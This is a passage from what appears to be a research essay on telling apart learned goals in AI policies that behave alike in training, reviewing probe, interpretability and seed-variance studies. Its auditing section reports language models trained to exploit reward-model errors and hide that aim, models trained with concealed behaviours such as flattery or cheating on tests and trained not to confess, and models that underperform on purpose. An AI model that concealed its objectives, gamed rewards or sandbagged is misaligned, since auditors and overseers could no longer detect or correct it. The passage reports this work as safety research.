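Kenton and colleagues' more general procedure tests each variable under every setting of the others, so it would detect both of these policies. But ten features with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Testing them all may be feasible for a frozen policy in a fast simulator, but it would rarely be if each combination required retraining. The procedure also covers only the variables that the analyst has included.

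### What a single action can reveal

Two policies can respond differently to a probe and still have the same goal. In another of Déletang and colleagues' mazes, two agents each saw a cue at the start showing which end held the reward. One agent had an internal memory. The other had none, so it kept track of the cue by walking along the wall on the correct side. When the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall, the agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6 percent of the time. The agent without memory did so 10.7 percent of the time after one cue and 0.4 percent after the other. Both had learned to collect the reward, and the push revealed a difference in how they did it.

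A failure to change behavior can be just as ambiguous. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in rooms where a locked door always blocked the reward, so it always needed a key. When they left the door open, the agent still collected the key 99.6 percent of the time. It might value keys for their own sake, or it might follow a fixed routine of getting the key and then going to the door. Placing extra keys off the routine's path could help separate these explanations.

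Longer episodes also provide more evidence. MacDermott and colleagues note that a larger decision problem gives a policy more opportunity to show that it is goal-directed. The highest possible score is 0.69 for one choice between two actions and 13.9 for twenty such choices. A goal that correctly predicts twenty choices after an edit is much better supported than one that predicts only the first step.

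## The case for looking at internal mechanisms

Every probe in the last section tested a policy by observing its actions. An analyst can also study the network that chooses those actions, and two networks can differ internally even in levels where they act the same. If A and B are networks of the same design and would act differently with the coin on the left, their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) must differ, even at *a* = 0. The proposition about identical training trajectories does not cover measures computed from parameters or from activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes an input.

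Whether an internal difference counts as a difference in goals depends on what a goal is.

### A summary of choices or something inside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defense of the behavioral view. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by assuming it has them and acts on them rationally. Someone playing chess against a computer can expect it to protect its queen without knowing anything about its program. Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, many different circuits could send an agent to the coin, and a person who understood only one of them would miss what they have in common.

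Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a similar idea into a calculation. They use Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to two explanations of a system's behavior: that it is a device mapping inputs to outputs, or that it is an agent acting to achieve a goal. This doesn't require examining the system's internals, but like any use of Bayes' rule on training behavior alone, it could not distinguish the coin goal from the right-end goal at *a* = 0.

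In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue instead for looking at internal mechanisms. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle effectively, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. They call a learned internal objective a mesa-objective and distinguish it from the behavioral objective, which is the one that perfect inference from behavior would recover. One reason they give for looking inside is that it helps predict what a network will do in unfamiliar situations. A network that searches may remain competent there but pursue the wrong objective, while a network with only useful habits may fail.

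The two views differ on a policy that is a huge table listing the right move for every possible corridor. If those moves always lead to the coin, the coin is the policy's goal in the behavioral sense, but the policy has no mesa-objective because it doesn't perform any search.

The role of internals in comparing A with B depends on what a goal is. If a goal summarizes a policy's choices across all environments, inspecting the network is a shortcut to predicting choices that nobody has tested, and an internal difference that could never change a choice is irrelevant. If a goal is a representation that directs action, the internals determine whether A and B have the same goal, and behavior is only evidence about those internals.

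### Finding the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and chooses each move from a small color image of the maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

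To find a pattern in these choices, the researchers first examined about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the model accounted for the number of steps, though an ideal cheese-seeker would consider only the steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues. Having several goals makes the network harder to classify than A or B.

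The researchers then examined the activations about halfway through the network, which form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They inspected images of these channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese.

A channel can track the cheese without influencing the agent's moves. To test whether the 11 channels influence them, they copied the channels' values from a run on one maze and inserted them while the network processed another. When the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore affect decisions mainly through the cheese's location, but other information they carry also has an effect.

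The researchers got a weaker result when they averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that track the cheese | 0.88 percent | 1.26 percent |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60 percent | 0.54 percent |

Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are somewhat smaller than their hypothesis predicts. They add that the average does not show whether the changes are small and widespread or concentrated at a few important squares.

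### Steering the agent by editing activations

In one experiment, the researchers changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, setting a value in a cheese-tracking channel to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and it worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

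To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated a score for the direct path to each square:

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps. The score is a kind of average probability of taking the correct next step. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.695 per step, an agent would have only a 2.6 percent chance of following a ten-step path without a wrong move, although it could make a mistake and still arrive. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese that the researchers did not find.

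They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to go toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In many mazes, subtracting the vector produced the same behavior as hiding the cheese. The edit may therefore have stopped the network from detecting the cheese without changing any preference for it. An agent that avoided cheese would also need to detect it, so finding a cheese detector is not enough to identify the agent's goal.

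The study did not test whether these methods would have separated two policies with the same training behavior, but the corridor at *a* = 0 shows how they could. If A's network has activations that track the coin, the analyst could edit them to indicate a coin on the left while the image still shows it on the right. A should then turn left, and B should continue right even if its network also has a coin detector.

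The analyst could also erase the coin signal while the policy plays ordinary training levels. A might then lose its way, while B should be unaffected. This would reveal a difference that comparing their ordinary training behavior could not, and the analyst would not need to build a new level. If erasing the signal had no effect, the policy could still be A, with a second coin detector that the analyst had missed.

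Editing activations has the same weaknesses as other counterfactual probes. A strange response may mean little, and the analyst still needs a hypothesis. Mini and colleagues knew to look for cheese, but someone who looked through all 128 channels might notice one that tracked an unexpected feature, such as wall color, and think to test it.

### Same answers, different computations

Swapping two units in the same layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters without changing any output. A useful comparison of two networks has to ignore such rearrangements, so the simplest method, measuring the distance between their parameters, fails.

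Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a more interesting difference in networks that add numbers modulo 59, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Many of these networks place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. Some then use what the researchers call the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles in the way that 10 o'clock plus 3 hours gives 1 o'clock. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and finds which slice of the circle the average falls in. If the inputs are m and n, the two algorithms score a possible answer c as follows:

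Clock: cos(w(m + n − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(m − n)/2)| × cos(w(m + n − c)),

where w sets the spacing around the circle. Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the extra factor in the second makes it smaller when m and n are nearly opposite each other on the circle. A network using the Pizza algorithm should therefore be less confident about such pairs.

Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern by measuring how much of the variation in the correct answer's score remains after accounting for the difference between m and n. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network. For one circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in all scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. Networks also combine several circles to compensate for each other's weaknesses. The Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8 percent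 with only one circle left and 91.4 percent with three.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. The Clock algorithm needs multiplication, and it became more common in networks with stronger attention, which can multiply inputs. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to it.

Both kinds of network answered every validation question correctly. Comparing their final answers on more sums would not distinguish them, because both would be right. They have different mechanisms, but there seems to be little reason to say they have different goals.

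Akarsh Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give another example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared networks that people evolved on a website, by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, with networks trained by ordinary methods to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but changing a single parameter could open or close the mouth in an evolved network's picture of a skull, while changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in less meaningful ways. They call the trained networks' internal organization a fractured entangled representation and suggest that it could harm later learning. Two networks that act alike now could therefore respond differently to more training, even if they have the same goal.

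### Comparing networks along a path

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, propose a comparison that is closer to goals. They call two classifiers mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input:

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of parameters and I(θ) is the set of changes that do not increase a network's loss. If changing the background affects only one classifier, they have different mechanisms. This definition is itself based on counterfactual probes, but the researchers connect it to a test in parameter space. They blend the two networks,

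θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂,

and measure the loss as t goes from 0 to 1. If the blended networks perform worse than a gradual change from one endpoint to the other would imply, there is a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after allowing for rearranged units, the two networks have different mechanisms.

One experiment used photographs with an added box whose position revealed the label. One network learned to use the box, and another learned from photographs without it. The loss rose along the straight line between the two networks' weights, although a curved path could avoid this rise.

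The test is attractive because an analyst could run it on A and B using only training levels, with return in place of loss. It also provides information about blended policies that is missing from the trajectories of A and B. However, Lubana and colleagues tested classifiers, so it is unclear how well their conjecture applies to policies. Finding a barrier also would not show which features the policies use, or whether those features relate to their goals.

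The absence of a barrier is even weaker evidence about whether two models use the same mechanism. Suppose a simple model predicts a label from w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ represents color, x₂ represents shape, and the two are always equal in training. The weights (1, 0) use only color and (0, 1) use only shape, but every weighted average of the two gives the same output on the training data, so no barrier separates them. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of this kind.

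They also use barriers to produce a network with a different mechanism. Their method continues training on 2,500 photographs without the box. During this training, it pushes the new network to the other side of a barrier from the old one and makes its internal representations of photographs with and without the box more alike. In one test, ordinary further training gave 75.7 percent accuracy without the box but only 23.6 percent when the box was in a random position. The new method gave 74.1 percent without the box and 73.4 percent with it in a random position. Goal-level enumeration needs something close to this method, because it has to turn one solution into another that relies on something else, but the researchers had to know about the box to remove it.

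### Ridge Rider

Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Ridge Rider*, search for different solutions by moving through parameter space in different directions. Their method starts near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but curves downward in some directions. These directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives H:

H e = λe, with λ < 0.

Ordinary training from a saddle point turns toward the direction with the strongest downward curvature, so repeated runs tend to find similar solutions. Ridge Rider sends a separate copy of the network along each direction of downward curvature, updates the direction after every step, and branches again when progress stops. Directions that lead to solutions differing only by a symmetry tend to have the same eigenvalue, so the search can try one and skip the others.

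In small decision trees, Ridge Rider often found more than 90 percent of the rewarding solutions, while ordinary gradient descent found at most half. The solutions were different routes to a reward, so the result does not show that the method finds different goals.

An experiment with colored digits is more relevant. The shape of a digit predicted its label 75 percent of the time. Color predicted it 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent of the time in the test. Standard training relied on color and scored 17.8 percent in the test, where guessing would score 50 percent. Ridge Rider scored 58.4 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for a method designed to find features that work across environments.

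This version of Ridge Rider looked for directions that consistently lowered the loss in both training environments. The difference between the environments helped it avoid relying on color. In the corridor at *a* = 0, the coin is on the right in every training level, so splitting those levels into two groups would not help in the same way.

### Auditing language models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether access to internals helps people discover a hidden goal. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) would rate highly, including exploiting their errors. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that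 included interpreting activations, trying unusual prompts and searching the training data. The fourth team could only chat with the model and failed. Because that team lacked both the internals and the training data, the result does not show how much the internals helped.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison with 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They taught each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

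An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 percent |
| Continuing raw text, with automated prompts | 58.0 percent |
| Writing the user's next message, with automated prompts | 53.2 percent |
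| Forcing the first words of an answer, with automated prompts | 51.6 percent |
| The same three tools without automated prompts | 34.5 to 35.0 percent |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3 percent |

The three best tools used only the model's behavior. In each, a second model wrote varied prompts, so the agent did not have to write them.

The results for internal tools depended on how the models had been trained. The easiest group had learned its behavior from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

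One model was skeptical of AI regulation, which the agent discovered in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, raised this to 8 of 16 by revealing features related to government and regulation. But two of the behavioral tools succeeded in 15 of 16. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. When the agent had that model write users' messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behavior in 15 of 16 runs for one version.

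Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better agents may use internal tools more. They also warn that their models' narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, so internal tools could do worse on models that acquired a behavior more diffusely.

However, AuditBench is a poor guide to the case of A and B. The investigator could write any prompt, which is like being able to build any level, and suitable prompts revealed the models' hidden behaviors. Internal tools should have the greatest advantage when nobody can create the situation that would reveal a difference. Also, some of the behaviors, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, are habits we would not normally call goals.

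Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work that is more favorable to internal tools. In an auditing game, behavior alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In another study, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training, and it identified the subject of that training much more accurately than prompt-based methods did.

### Counting mechanisms instead of goals

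The main objection to comparing internals is that many mechanisms can serve the same goal. Suppose that in the corridor, A subtracts the agent's position from the coin's and uses the sign to choose a direction. A new policy, D, instead has one detector for a coin on the left and another for a coin on the right. A and D make the same choice in every possible corridor.

| Pair | Goals | Actions at *a* = 0 | Internal computation | Actions with the coin on the left |
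|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | different | the same | different | different |
| A and D | the same | the same | different | the same |

A search that rewards internal differences could therefore return many ways to compute the coin's direction, just as one that rewards behavioral differences could return many routes to the coin.

Researchers may not agree on how many mechanisms there are, and the number depends on how closely they look. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. They studied neurons in groups instead of one at a time, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm with equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise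 finds one abstract algorithm in both, despite differences in detail.

A single network can also have several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) studies networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. We could describe XOR as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first," which involve different intermediate steps.

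The researchers tested whether an algorithm explained the network by changing one of the algorithm's intermediate values, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still matched. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both in several places in the same network. They also found many parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and several valid interpretations of each part.

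This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a goal is a particular internal representation. If two incompatible explanations pass every test, those tests cannot establish which representation directs the policy. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria.

Having several explanations that fit matters less on the behavioral view, where an explanation only needs to predict choices. If two explanations predict the same choice in every level, an analyst can use either. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so there were no untested cases where the explanations could differ. A policy has many untested cases, so two explanations could fit everything it does in training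 but predict different choices when the coin is on the left. The analyst would then face the same ambiguity as before.

Comparing internals need not lead to overcounting if we ask how each difference would change behavior. The internal difference between A and B predicts that they will behave differently when the coin moves to the left, and one test can confirm it. The difference between A and D predicts no such split, so they count as having one goal. Checking these predictions still requires new levels or probes, but the internals can make the search much shorter. If inspection shows that a policy responds to only three of twenty binary features, there are eight combinations to test instead of more than a million. This reduction depends on finding every feature that matters, and Mini and colleagues did not find all the ways their network located cheese.

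## Do policies that train alike end up with different goals?

Each remedy described so far compares existing policies. If training in the corridor at *a* = 0 always produced B, testing each new policy with the coin on the left, or inspecting its network, would only find B again. The value of the remedies therefore depends on how often training runs that look alike produce different goals. In the experiments below, the share of runs with a second goal ranges from about half to one in several hundred.

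### A hundred agents trained to find a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, so it seemed to have learned the target's color rather than its shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) identified a problem with this test. The program shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only a fifth of the time.

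They built a simpler maze, 5 squares by 5 with no dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colors to keep them visible. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels, each with two objects. To measure competence, they counted the steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent needed 4 on average, and one moving at random needed 96. To measure preference, they recorded which object the agent reached first. An agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so they counted reaching the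 same object first in 80 percent of levels as a full preference.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, though several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent, so the same training procedure had produced capable agents with opposite preferences.

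### How the agents see yellow

The explanation lies mostly in how a computer stores color. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and which it comes to rely on is arbitrary.

On a black background, a green line does not appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on the red grid can see only the gem and goes to it. An agent that relies on the green grid can see both objects, and the green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training in that grid.

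Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by training 100 more agents on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents that had a preference split roughly evenly. The agents' choices in this test accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the color grid explains much of this preference but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape also affected its choices.

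Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which appears in only one grid, and expected them all to generalize alike. The agents again split about evenly, this time between a yellow line and a red gem, and the split remains unexplained.

Relying on the red grid counts as a goal under the behavioral definition, because "reach whatever shows up in red" predicts what the agent does in new mazes. If "goal" means an internal representation, the reliance could instead be a quirk of perception. All these agents might have the line as their goal, with some of them misperceiving it.

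### One agent in 512

In the largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, which gives the agents more ways to find the line. The researchers then tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent, Agent-439, was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Only one agent in 512 consistently chose the full color match over the familiar shape. This rarity is surprising, because a person who watched the training might well have guessed "go to white things" as one of the first alternatives to the intended goal.

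Suppose that each run has a probability p of producing such an agent. The chance of getting at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so for a 95 percent chance we need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

At p = 1/512 this comes to about 1,530 runs. Even 512 further runs would have only a 63 percent chance of producing another.

A rate based on a single case is very uncertain. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92.

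| Rate of the rare goal | Runs for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Processor time at 40 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | about 3 hours |
| 1 in 92 | 275 | about 180 hours |
| 1 in 512 | about 1,530 | about 1,020 hours |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 | about 40,000 hours |

In the original maze, where each run took 40 hours, 1,530 runs would keep one processor busy for seven years.

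The interval also doesn't account for how the researchers found Agent-439. They searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and such a search will nearly always find an agent that is unique in some way. If they had chosen this preference in advance, they might have found no agent with it. The preference is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, though, since it held across 1,000 levels.

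### The same last goal after different first goals

Earlier training, like the random seed, can lead agents to learn different goals from the same task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied what agents had learned earlier. Each maze contained one target object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, in one of three colors and four shapes. They trained 12 agents on one target each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second target from the eight that were red or black. The main analysis used the 12 original agents and the 96 copies, for a total of 108.

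To find out what the agents preferred, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new color and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes for every pair.

An agent trained to find one object at a time might have behaved erratically when it met two. Brown and Young checked by giving each object a score, much like a chess rating, so that

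P(agent chooses X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers 298 agents, including 190 from a later experiment, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A list of scores therefore described the agents' choices well, although nothing in training had required the choices to be that consistent.

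The most useful comparison is between agents with the same last target. One agent trained only on a red cross, and 12 trained on some object before the red cross. In the last stage, they all had the same task in the same kind of maze. However, the agent that first learned to find a blue diamond still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first target scored much higher than in agents that never trained on them.

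A record of the first stage of training would show that these agents trained differently, but a record of the last stage probably would not. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so chance could explain some differences between individual agents, but it is a poor explanation for an average over dozens of histories.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its list of targets. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w. Each object has a feature vector φ that marks its color and shape, and its value to the agent is

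v = φ · Sw.

The table S records how strongly each feature drives learning and how much training on one feature carries over to others. When the target is the only object in the maze, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

The model then simulates training by adjusting w to increase

J = P + τ[−P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)].

The first term rewards success. The second term is largest when P is one half, which keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect, and τ sets its weight. Setting the slope of J to zero shows that training stops when v = 1/τ. If w₀ is the state before a stage of training, the state after it is

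w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Training adds just enough value to the target's features to make up what the target still lacks. Other features keep the value they had.

For example, let τ = 1, start every value at zero, and let S treat all features equally with no spillover. Training on a red cross raises its value from 0 to 1, with "red" and "cross" each gaining 0.5. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, "red" is already worth 0.5 when training on the red cross begins. The red cross then needs to gain only 0.5 more, so each of its features gains 0.25.

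| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Choice between red ring and blue diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | red ring |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | blue diamond |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | red ring |

All three agents value the red cross equally, so the model predicts equal performance in the last stage of training. But the second agent makes the opposite choice from the other two when given a red ring and a blue diamond. The third agent values red more and crosses less than the first. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their real agents, where the preference for a feature shared by both targets grew stronger and limited the preference for the new feature.

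They measured the model's errors by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Method of prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Model given only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Model given all stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Model given all stages in order | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

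The bottom row shows the best result any set of scores could achieve. Knowing the last stage closes about 59 percent of the gap between guessing and that limit, and knowing the whole history closes 79 percent. The last target therefore matters most, but earlier ones add a good deal. The order of the stages adds little on average, although reversing it changed some agents' preferences considerably when the two targets shared a feature.

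The model also did well on a kind of history it was not fitted to. After Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one target, its error on agents with two targets was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing. These results come from one kind of network and one kind of maze, and the model assumes that the values of color and shape add together.

### A descriptor made of preferences

A vector of scores like these could replace the usual behavior descriptor in a quality-diversity search. For a policy π and m test objects, it would be

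desc(π) = (score of object 1, …, score of object m).

The search would still require good performance in training, but it would sort policies by what they choose when two possible targets conflict. The first two agents in the example would go in different cells, even though they value the red cross equally. Two agents that take different routes to the same object would usually go in the same cell. In the corridor, separate scores for the coin and the right end would put A and B in different cells and A and A′ in the same cell. Brown and Young used the scores to study training histories but did not run such a search.

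The number of episodes is one difficulty. Testing 276 pairs for 100 episodes each takes 27,600 episodes per agent, and a quality-diversity search may evaluate many thousands of policies. The archive would also be large, since ten scores with five levels each would make nearly 10 million cells. Brown and Young found that their model needed only eight numbers, which would reduce this to about 390,000. Compressing the scores further would shrink the archive more, but it could hide the unusual preferences that the search should find.

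The descriptor also covers only features the analyst puts into the test objects. For example, an agent that prefers whatever is to its right would get similar scores for every object if the positions were random.

### A hundred language classifiers

Researchers saw this kind of variation earlier in classifiers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. They trained 100 copies further on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

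All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new, ordinary examples. On pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The low-scoring models seemed to classify any sentence made from the first sentence's words as implied by it.

The copies resemble A and B only loosely, because two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the ordinary examples on average. Their equal scores therefore hid some differences that were visible without a special test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which grouping the 100 models by barriers in the loss gave nearly the same two groups as grouping them by their answers to such word-overlap questions. This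 gives some support to the barrier test of Lubana and colleagues, at least for classifiers.

### Why most runs may share one proxy

The BERT study also contains evidence that copies trained alike can behave alike. McCoy and colleagues sorted their special test questions into six categories, and accuracy varied dramatically between copies in only one. Even in that category, none of the 100 copies scored above 4 percent on passive pairs like "the senators were helped by the managers" and "the senators helped the managers".

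The same often happens in reinforcement learning, as it did when Langosco and colleagues repeated their experiments with different seeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their theorem about loose margins shows only that a policy with the proxy goal is possible, because it does not model what networks tend to learn. However, the low returns in their maze games were averages over several seeds, which suggests that most runs had learned the proxy.

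Simplicity is one possible reason. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post based on a conversation at a summer school, argues that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so it takes up more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to end there. Suppose that a second goal needs three more parameters to fall within a particular tenth of their range. It would occupy a thousandth of the space, and a random search would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding it. The post presents the argument as a guess and proposes experiments to test it. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more, which fits Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist.

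What counts as simple is hard to predict. Although both groups used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, in small mazes, shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than color did, while most agents in the first test by Ramanauskas and Şimşek chose the gem that matched in color. In the color study, the agents trained on a yellow line against black split about evenly between red and green, which should have been about equally easy to use. Perhaps we should expect seeds to differ mainly when two cues are about equally easy to learn. The even split among agents trained on a red line may need another explanation, since that line appeared in only one grid.

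A handful of identical results is weak evidence that no other goal is possible. If ten runs all lead to the same goal, the chance of a different goal could still be up to 26 percent per run, at the 95 percent confidence level. If 100 runs all lead to the same goal, that limit falls to about 3 percent.

### Finding policies that training rarely produces

A better measurement does not help if the search never produces the rare policy. If the search produces 100 copies of B, all 100 will go right on every held-out level. A probe that moves the coin will give the same result for all 100, and comparing the networks may turn up several mechanisms for going right but no policy whose goal is the coin.

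Each remedy therefore needs a way to produce unusual policies as well as recognize them. For held-out environments, training policies to disagree on the new levels can produce unusual ones. Probes could also help produce them if the search rewarded policies for responding differently to the probes, as a preference descriptor would. For internal mechanisms, the closest equivalents are methods that push a network across a barrier or send copies of it in different directions through parameter space.

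Changing the training history is another option, and it may take much less compute than changing seeds. Brown and Young got 13 histories for each final target from 13 agents, and many of those agents had clearly different preferences. However, a designer has to choose the earlier targets, and so has to guess which features might matter. Training on the final task may also remove an earlier goal that conflicts with it.

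A search could also build on rare policies when they appear. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained many small networks and found that a small share solved new problems, at least partly, by recombining skills they had learned. Liška et al. suggest combining ordinary training with an evolutionary method that favors this minority. To find policies with different goals, a search could keep Agent-439, make altered copies of it, and test those for further differences. But it would first need to find a policy like Agent-439, or at least one that leans slightly in that direction.

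### The argument about large models

Nobody can retrain a leading language model 1,500 times to see which goals it ends up with, so the case that such models could behave the same in training but have different goals rests partly on argument. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) give a clear version of this argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

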